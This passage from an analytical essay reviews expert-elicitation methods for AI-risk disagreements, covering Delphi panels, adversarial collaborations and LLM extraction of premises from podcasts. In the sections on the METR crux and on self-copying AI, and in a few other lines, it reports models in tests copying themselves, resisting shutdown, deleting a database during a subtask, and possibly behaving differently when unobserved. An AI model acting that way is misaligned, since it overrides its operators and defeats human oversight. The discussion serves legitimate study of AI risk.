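| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
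| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks were found to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts about the combined probability. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

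The figures are averages, so they don't show whether the experts agree. The average is 10% whether all ten experts say 10% or nine say 1% and one says 91%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

For the second scenario, the researchers described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear safety doesn't depend on keeping costs down and AI safety shouldn't either.

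### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study's threshold for catastrophe groups a million deaths with a $100 billion loss and intangible harms such as a total surveillance state. A $100 billion loss is as bad as a million deaths only if each life is worth $100,000. American regulators often value a life at around $10 million, which would put a million deaths at $10 trillion.

Two experts can therefore give the same answer and believe quite different things:

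| | Over a million deaths | Fewer deaths, but over $100 billion lost | Only intangible harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 1% | 18% | 1% | 20% |
| Quentin | 15% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

Petra might want banks to spend more on preventing fraud, while Quentin might want controls on the equipment for making viruses.

Petra and Quentin are invented, but the experts' written comments suggest that the real panel differed in similar ways. One expert wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. On that reading, ordinary fraud continuing at its present rate would count as a catastrophe. Another pointed out that the threshold would be reached if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were unemployed for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing. A third imagined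 an AI using its control of laboratory experiments to create a virus that kills humanity.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this problem. They say experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They reply that comparing such varied harms required a common scale, so they adapted the best ones they could find and tested the result on six experts. After the test they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion, because some risks already do that much damage every year. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

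The reply explains why the scale exists, but we can't tell from it what each expert had in mind. Asking separately for the probability of a million deaths would have shown this, though it would have added one question per risk and scenario.

The distinction matters for policy because a standard for tolerating deaths doesn't automatically apply to a financial loss. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, states that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper supports a similar statement with guidance from two American agencies responsible for dams, where the main concern is loss of life.

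The survey also had no baseline for harm without AI. When Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the results in a forum post, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they would change little, the experts may have been describing dangers that AI has become associated with but hasn't increased.

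### Where the panel still disagreed

Saeri and colleagues don't report how far answers moved between rounds or whether the spread narrowed, but they say their data are public, so someone could calculate both. Any movement would probably understate how many experts had doubts, because the later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, and keeping them took no effort.

The paper does report the panel's final ratings. Besides the severity of each risk, experts rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to it and how responsible each group was for addressing it. The researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with a majority exactly at the median. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median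 of "moderately vulnerable".

Part of this contrast may come from the definition. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the answers must be 5, so the majority condition is almost satisfied. But a median of 3 can occur with far fewer than half the answers at 3. The paper also gives the required majority as 60% in one place and 50% in another, and some figure captions leave the condition out.

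The researchers asked participants to choose up to three risks that worried them most, and the answers were widely scattered. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of participants. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5%, so even the top concern was only about twice as popular as chance would predict.

Saeri and colleagues classify disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical and disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. They found more disagreement about the severity of misalignment, dangerous capabilities and other risks that have no historical record.

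The comments suggest that much of the disagreement was also about definitions. One expert argued that AI users would suffer from attacks on AI systems but weren't "exposed" to them, because the attacks target developers and deployers. Another rated regulators as minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for crimes. Many others rated regulators highly, presumably because they took "responsible" to mean having a duty to act. Wording the question more clearly might settle that difference in a way that more data on fraud wouldn't.

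Even the dispute about misalignment was partly about the meaning of "goal". The organisers gave experts an AI-generated summary of the panel's comments, including some experts' doubts that AI has true goals. One expert replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while carrying out a subtask is pursuing a goal in the relevant sense, whether or not it has goals like a person's. Someone who accepted that definition might raise their estimate without changing their beliefs about what AI systems will do.

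### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) is a policy Delphi study of how Europe should govern AI. Of the 203 experts invited in April 2024, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. The 29 participants came mostly from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, and only three came from industry.

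The first questionnaire asked separately how likely and how desirable various developments were, which keeps forecasts apart from value judgments. The table counts the experts who chose one of the top two answers on each five-point scale.

| Statement | Likely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 18 of 22 | 0 of 21 |
| Strong global bodies or treaties will govern AI by the end of the decade | 6 of 22 | 18 of 21 |
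| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on ever-larger models | 3 of 22 | 10 of 21 |
| EU regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies away | 4 of 22 | 1 of 21 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the main result a desirability–probability gap, because experts thought the policies they most wanted were among the least likely. Global governance and citizen panels on AI both showed this pattern. For this panel, another debate about whether global governance is a good idea would probably achieve little, and it would be more useful to ask what makes it so unlikely.

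The experts agreed fairly strongly that future-proof regulation depends on giving authorities enough resources to enforce it. About 80% opposed relying on industry to regulate itself, though only one person from industry took part in that round.

Some apparent agreement comes from how the researchers measured it. They counted a statement as having high consensus when over 80% of answers fell in two neighbouring categories. The statement about restricting larger models met this threshold because nine experts thought it unlikely and nine were neutral, but those two groups don't agree in any useful sense.

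An average rank may hide a sharp division among experts. Twenty-one experts ranked five priorities for AI governance, and transparent, fair and trustworthy AI came first, with an average rank of 2.81. But its interquartile range was 4, the largest possible when ranks run from 1 to 5, so at least six experts must have ranked it first and at least six last. Either the panel was deeply divided about its top priority or some experts read the scale backwards, which could easily happen when 1 means most important. The second round didn't settle which explanation was right, because it dropped ranking questions after experts found them difficult.

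Experts gave similar numerical ratings of how risky AI would be, but their written comments showed that some were concerned with harm to society in the near and medium term and others with long-term existential risk. They also disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced systems. One expert considered talk of safety partly reductive but thought it might still get countries to cooperate.

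Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the policy Delphi suits a fast-changing subject like AI, although they found more consensus, or at least neutrality, than they had expected. They report that the comments revealed differences that were not visible in the ratings. But they gave the panel only general findings from the first round and asked mostly new questions in the second, partly because seven newcomers had joined. So the experts had little chance to answer one another's arguments, and the results can't show how far their views converged.

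### Why answers converge

In most of RAND's experiments, according to Dalkey, a wide spread of answers in the first round narrowed in the following rounds. That could happen for several reasons:

- People learn a fact or argument they hadn't considered.
- They discover that they had misunderstood the question.
- They move towards the median because it is the median.
- People with unusual views leave the panel.

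Only the first two improve anyone's understanding of the subject or the question. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and the organisers tell them only that the median is 5%. If everyone moves halfway towards the median, their answers become 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 12.5% and 32.5%. The range has halved, though nobody has heard an argument. The average has also fallen from 17.6% to 11.3%, which would matter in a study that reports averages.

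Moving towards the median can still be reasonable. If the other experts are competent and reached their views independently, their answers are evidence. But the expert who began at 60% may have had a good reason that the others lacked, and an answer of 32.5% makes that reason harder to notice.

In the comments that Saeri and colleagues published, some experts gave reasons for revising their ratings. One raised a rating of schools' vulnerability from minimal to high after reading the panel's comments, and explained how several AI tools used together could leak student records or repeat each other's mistakes. Another raised several ratings of harm from competition after concluding that pressure to deploy quickly could be an underlying cause of many severe accidents.

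Others stuck to their own ratings or moved away from the panel's. One kept a high rating for every group's vulnerability to false information while acknowledging that this might not be the consensus. Another raised several ratings for overreliance on AI, although the panel's were low, arguing that people stop checking systems that are nearly always right.

These comments show that some experts engaged with the arguments, but not how many. The researchers chose three to five comments for each risk, looking for clear, concrete and distinct reasoning that reflected wider patterns. Someone who moved a rating from 5 to 4 because the histogram peaked there would have had little reason to comment. Dropouts could also matter, since 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds.

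*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), published by RAND itself, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended more rigorous questionnaires for anything beyond informal exploration. This is a good reason not to treat convergence as a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the answers converged.

An experiment could separate the causes of convergence by randomly assigning experts to answer again with no feedback, the median only, the reasons only, or both. If experts who saw only the median converged as much as those who saw both, the reasons would probably have contributed little. Saeri and colleagues showed their panel histograms and comments together, so their study doesn't allow this comparison.

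### A Delphi designed to find cruxes

A Delphi study that aimed to find cruxes would need to record more than each round's ratings:

- **What each expert means.** Before seeing any feedback, experts would say which outcomes they have in mind, with separate probabilities for deaths, financial losses and loss of freedom.
- **What would change their minds.** They would estimate the chance of some event by 2030, and the risk of catastrophe if it happens. The organisers could then calculate the value of information and the value of discrimination for each pair of experts.
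- **Why they revise.** Each change would come with a reason, such as a new fact, a new argument, a different reading of the question or trust in the panel.
- **What they think the other side believes.** Experts would predict the opposing group's answer and main reason, and that group would judge whether the description was fair.

The organisers would show participants each other's reasons and collect revised answers before revealing the median. They would also track each person's answers through every round, so that they could tell whether the results shifted because people changed their minds or because the panel's membership changed. Such a study could succeed even if the answers stayed as widely spread as they were at the start, provided each side could now describe the other's reasons correctly and name a question that might change its own view.

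All this would take time, so the study would have to cover fewer risks. The experts in the MIT and Queensland study already had to provide as many as 38 numbers for each risk they rated, and on average they claimed expertise in about eight risks. Examining two or three risks closely would be more realistic.

Questioning experts in written rounds is slow. An expert who finds an anonymous argument unclear has to wait weeks for a clarification, which may never come. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together directly, might resolve some of the disagreements their Delphi study could not.

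## Adversarial collaborations on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would settle it. They can question each other directly, unlike Delphi panellists, who see only anonymous answers.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical article, reply and rejoinder. He also used it himself. In 1998 he and two opponents published a paper on the psychology of regret with the subtitle *A debate and partial resolution*. Procedures vary, but a collaboration often goes like this:

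1. Each side describes the other's position until the other side accepts the description as fair.
2. The two sides agree on a study for which they predict different results, and write down in advance which results would change their minds.
3. A neutral arbiter settles arguments about the design and sometimes analyses the data.
4. The two sides publish the results together, whichever side they favour, and state what they still disagree about.

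### What past collaborators report

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated, often explaining that each side had turned out to be right under different conditions. One scholar said that people seldom change their minds but do become a little more open-minded.

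None of the 29 said the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. When a result favours one side, somebody on the other side should be able to say so. The people whose theories did badly may not have replied to the survey, or they may have replied but not thought the results favoured their opponent.

Most of the scholars found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better. When asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, though nine of those would need the right opponent or question. They advised choosing opponents with care, appointing an arbiter whom both sides trust, involving junior researchers who are less attached to either theory, and writing everything down. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental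 condition was which.

These reports are probably too favourable. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had worked on a finished or nearly finished project. Collaborations that collapsed early are hard to find because they seldom produce a publication. Tetlock and Clark also advocate the method and have taken part in such collaborations themselves.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

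The Forecasting Research Institute ran its adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. It published a full report in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the project in *Risk Analysis*. The participants looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, since they couldn't run an experiment to find out.

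The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the Institute's earlier tournament, and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in particular fields. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

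Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and each had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side to look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative.

| Estimated chance of existential catastrophe | Before | After |
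|---|---|---|
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Worried group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so they showed no consistent movement towards the worried group. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

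Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the discussions don't seem to be the main reason. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out in March, and one of the three went from 60% to 30% partly because public attitudes had changed so much. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. There was no comparison group of people who followed the news that spring without taking part, so we can't tell how much effect the 80 hours and the 31 hours had.

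The definition of catastrophe explains little of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was about ten times their median for existential catastrophe, but it was still 1%, compared with 32% for the other group.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Some readers of the earlier tournament's results had suspected that participants didn't know the other side's arguments. To test this, the researchers asked everyone at the end of the 2023 project for the three best arguments on each side. The lists matched fairly well. Worried participants correctly reported that sceptics think extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported that worried participants think alignment is difficult, that progress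 has been fast, and that competition makes developers careless.

The report describes this as moderate evidence against misunderstanding in its summary and as strong evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the worried group's list of the sceptics' arguments left out two that the sceptics gave themselves. These were that 2100 is too soon for AI to be so dangerous, and that there is little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that timelines and dangerous goals are two of the main causes of the disagreement. Each person could name only three arguments, so leaving one out does not prove they were unaware of it. A better test would have asked each side to mark the other's summaries without knowing who wrote them.

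The sceptics also had more opportunity to learn about the opposing case. Before the project began, they received a reading list on the dangers of AI, and most of them later attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The report describes no equivalent sceptical reading for the worried group. The project is therefore evidence that more exposure to the case for AI risk would not convert sceptics, but weaker evidence that more exposure to scepticism would not reassure the worried group.

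### Cruxes for each side

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, making 33 in all, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four questions, including one with a deadline of 2070.

The table shows how informative some of the best questions for 2030 were to the median participant in each group, as a share of the maximum value of information.

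| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment convinces most people who have studied it | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
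| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people it already trusts change their minds. After that, the worried group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and actual harmful behaviour by AI. Research that settled one group's doubts would often leave the other's unresolved.

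Rosenberg and colleagues report that, apart from this trust in like-minded people, the two groups' top questions did not overlap. That is true of the raw scores, but when the questions are ranked by share of the maximum, the one about METR comes second for the sceptics and is in the top five for the worried group.

The METR question was also the most promising one for reducing disagreement. When the researchers paired every sceptic with every worried participant, it was expected to reduce disagreement the most in 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question came first in more than seven. The report illustrates its effect with a sceptic and a worried participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

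| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if an evaluator finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if none does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The value of discrimination is 5.35% of the pair's disagreement. The report converts this to a reduction of 1.2 points, apparently by taking 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. But the percentage measures a change on a logarithmic scale, not in points. Weighting the two possible gaps by the pair's combined probability of a finding, 22%, gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point lower.

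The gap between Blake and Yael would narrow if no evaluator found these abilities by the end of 2030, because Yael would become less worried. If an evaluator did find them, the gap would grow by more than seven percentage points, because Blake would barely react. The median sceptic would react much more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

Some worried participants thought such a finding might even be reassuring, since it would show that testers can catch dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic, James, objected that an AI might have all three abilities "only barely", and that the discovery would make people strengthen their precautions.

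The answers to other questions would probably widen the disagreement. Riley, a worried participant, would lower a risk estimate of 30% to 15% if the named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.0000001%, wouldn't change it in either case. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so both should expect to disagree more by 2030.

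### Self-copying AI since 2023

AI agents have become far better at the practical work needed to copy themselves. They often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and installing a program on a rented server is a much smaller job. In laboratory tests, some models have copied themselves to another machine or interfered with attempts to switch them off.

The METR question requires an evaluator to conclude that leading systems can plan their own replication, acquire what they need and successfully resist deactivation, either in the real world or in a close simulation of it. Success at separate tasks is not enough. It is unclear what counts as successfully resisting deactivation. Some readers might accept an AI that rents servers from several companies and restarts any copy that gets switched off, but stricter readers might require one that can hide in other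 people's data centres while governments search for it.

This vagueness could undermine the crux. Sceptics may have pictured the mildest event that would count, and worried participants a frightening one. If so, they reacted differently partly because they imagined different events. If evaluators announce a positive finding before 2030, it would be useful for the participants to say whether it is the one they had in mind.

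### How firm the answers were

The researchers asked participants twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two increasingly large disasters by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said 37%, well above the group's usual estimate. After about an hour, the median was 17%, below the usual estimate, presumably because some participants decided that people would respond to the warning. Individual answers after the longer period ranged from 6% to 90%.

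Most of the cruxes received only ten minutes of consideration each, so their exact ranking deserves little weight. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sample was too small to reliably distinguish many of the questions from one another. The METR question was among the few whose high rank held up.

People also seem to predict their own changes of mind poorly. Worried participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but in the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention. They may have been responding to a wider change in attitudes rather than to any single policy, in which case a question about policies would have missed what mattered to them.

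The researchers also didn't ask how people would react to several events together. Someone might ignore a self-copying AI or a rigged election alone but become very worried after both. The best single question closes about 5% of the gap, but all the news up to 2030 could close more.

### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The researchers then asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of several disasters: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

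| When the first such disaster happens | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the worried group put the chance of disaster at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics' three earlier rows add up to almost 40%, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. Either way, the two groups are much closer than they are on extinction by 2100. Many sceptics found even their own low figures alarming. One of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

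The two groups agree partly because their totals combine different disasters. For the period before 2100, the median worried participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction, while the median sceptic gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI and make life much worse. Most of the sceptics' 7.6% total for this century must therefore come from disasters that people survive. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, so the 30% and 40% figures for that period may mean little more than "quite possibly".

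Part of the disagreement is about timing. Participants were asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among sceptics, three of whom said never. Yet both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century.

Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines might take much longer to master physical work than mental work. Societies might also decide not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 4%. So a sceptic could see AI surpass mathematicians and programmers and still have no reason to move the date of 2450 very far. Progress in robotics or rapid adoption across the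 economy would test these reasons more directly.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two years later, another group of opponents tried to find near-term cruxes and failed. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. That month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

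Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a CSET workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Its eleven points of agreement are, in brief:

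1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
2. Strong AGI, if it arrived in the near future, would not be a normal technology.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
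8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the AI industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret, rapid increase in AI capability would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The policy points are the most useful, because the two sides can support the same audits and whistleblower protections without agreeing about superintelligence. They still disagree about safeguards other than alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think these can provide much of the protection if alignment fails, while *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail once AI becomes much more capable than people.

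Some of the agreement about the future comes from cautious wording. All the signatories accept that it is "possible" for AI to beat the best humans on a long list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Two people who thought this 15% and 80% likely could both sign that sentence. The signatories also say none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. The participants in the 2023 project had to give numbers, which makes it harder to agree but lets readers check more easily whether they did.

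The statement contains a crux, but it could take a decade to resolve, and the workshop was meant to find questions that would resolve sooner. Both sides agree that strong AGI within a decade would mean the "normal technology" view had failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Because the two sides agree on what strong AGI within a decade would mean but disagree about how likely it is, the question should have a high value of discrimination.

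### The shared forecasts in 2026

One forecast has already failed. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 AI solved the Millennium Prize problem that helped to change Patel's mind. Solving such a problem is a discovery by any ordinary standard. Defenders of the forecast could reply that mathematics is not an experimental science, or that people chose the problem, but the forecast makes neither distinction. Two groups with opposite views of AI's future made the same mistake, so their agreement was weak evidence that the forecast was right.

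The forecast about benchmarks has been more accurate, since by late 2026 AI had largely solved many tests that were hard a year earlier. People still do most jobs, as both sides expected.

The forecast about AI research is difficult to score. The statement predicts that automating parts of AI research will speed up progress, but "not dramatically", until strong AGI arrives. METR has since found a doubling of pace at Anthropic, but nobody specified how large a speedup would count as dramatic.

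The agreement about dates may not have lasted either. In November 2025, all the signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, in the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. If Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their earlier view, the two sides now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find at the workshop.

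Both sides promised to keep working together on metrics that would show early which future is coming. To be useful, a metric would have to follow from their theories. *AI 2027* treats AI's limited ability to do research as the main obstacle to progress, one that automation could remove. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacle is the need for feedback from the real world, which better research alone can't supply.

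One reader who commented on the statement suggested asking whether AI will learn to book complicated trips from ten examples or need ten thousand. Another possible metric is the extent to which faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to work that nobody can check automatically. If progress speeds up on both kinds of work, Narayanan and Kapoor should be more worried. If it speeds up only on well-specified tasks, the timeline in *AI 2027* should be longer.

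### When opponents can run an experiment

Adversarial collaborators who can collect data don't have to wait until 2030 for evidence. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) examines a dispute about how people judge the make-up of a crowd. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed over whether the overestimate is larger when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live.

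Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them and suggested experiments. The researchers refined the suggested experiments into two preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting data. The studies varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants did exaggerate more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

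The experiment probably contributed more to this than the language models did. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so they can't say whether the models saved time or produced a better design. They suggest that a model could also make the process seem fairer, because it belongs to neither camp.

Adversarial collaborations don't always settle which side is right. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested whether resistance to changing beliefs in response to evidence is greatest on the political right, greatest at both extremes, or about equal across the spectrum. Their subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question", sums up the result of two preregistered studies with 6,181 people.

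A test that both sides accept may also miss the main point of their dispute. Researchers in INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, describe this problem in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. Every theory has to make a prediction about each experiment, and some can do so only with extra assumptions. Supporters of those theories then have little confidence in the prediction and lose little if it fails. Looking for a test that suits everyone can also lead to one that concerns only a side issue.

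The 2023 project had a similar difficulty. Its questions had to have answers by 2030, while the sceptics' main doubts were about what AI would do decades or centuries later. But some component questions about AI risk can be tested experimentally now. Opponents could jointly design a test of whether training gives models goals that their developers didn't intend, or whether models that behave well under observation behave differently when they think nobody is watching. They would need to agree beforehand on how much each result should change their estimates. Otherwise a sceptic could dismiss a worrying result as an artefact of the laboratory, and a worried researcher could dismiss a reassuring one by saying that a more capable model would have hidden its goals.

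## Extracting positions from interviews and policy proposals

Most people who argue about AI will never spend weeks in an adversarial collaboration, but many have given long interviews or published detailed plans. An analyst can divide those texts into premises without the speakers' help and can compare people who have never met. But an analyst working only from the text can't ask the speakers what they meant, and has to guess at whatever they left unsaid.

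### From podcast interviews to premises

Koçak and colleagues applied their five premise types to nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, carry out each step separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compares their answers with the source and decides on the final version. The steps are:

1. The models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
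2. From each summary they extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and label each premise by type. They also add premises that the guest never stated but that the argument needs in order to make sense.
3. They label each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. Within a topic, they pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person and ask whether the same speaker could hold both. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement.
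5. In the remaining pairs, they look for premises that make incompatible claims about the same thing.
6. For each clash of premises, they ask whether it would disappear if the speakers settled one of their other clashes. If it would, it is derivative. If not, it is a root of the disagreement.

The extraction produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. A typical conclusion rests on five premises, and 76% of conclusions have at least one unstated premise. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different person gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs as disagreements and identified at least one conflict between premises in all but 49.

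A count of roots by type means little by itself, because guests state far more facts than definitions. Koçak and colleagues therefore calculate the share each type would have if every premise were equally likely to be disputed. In their comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy, for example, 12 of the 23 premises are factual, so the expected share of factual roots is 52%, but only one of the three roots is factual.

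The table gives each type's average share of the roots, with the expected share in brackets.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | under 1% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

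On existential risk, causal beliefs and forecasts account for two-thirds of the roots. Forecasts matter even more in the debate about jobs, where optimists expect new work to replace what machines take over, as it has before, and many pessimists think AI will break that pattern. The debate about AI companions has the largest shares for values and definitions, since people disagree about whether a relationship with a machine can count as real. But this debate includes only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither share is significantly above its expected value.

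The three debates differ more clearly in how often the two sides contradict each other. Pairs of opposing conclusions were incompatible 82% of the time on existential risk, 37% on jobs and 26% on companionship. For example, someone could believe both that AI companions comfort isolated people and that companies will use them to manipulate customers.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven clashes between their arguments, three of which are roots (the forecast, causal and factual questions described earlier). On the forecast, LeCun expects systems about as smart as a cat to come first, which would let developers add guardrails at each stage, while Yampolskiy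 expects systems to keep improving until they modify themselves. On the other two, LeCun argues that good AI systems can stop rogue ones and that new technology has a long history of countermeasures. Yampolskiy answers both by arguing that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

The other four disagreements supposedly follow from the forecast. In one, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine.

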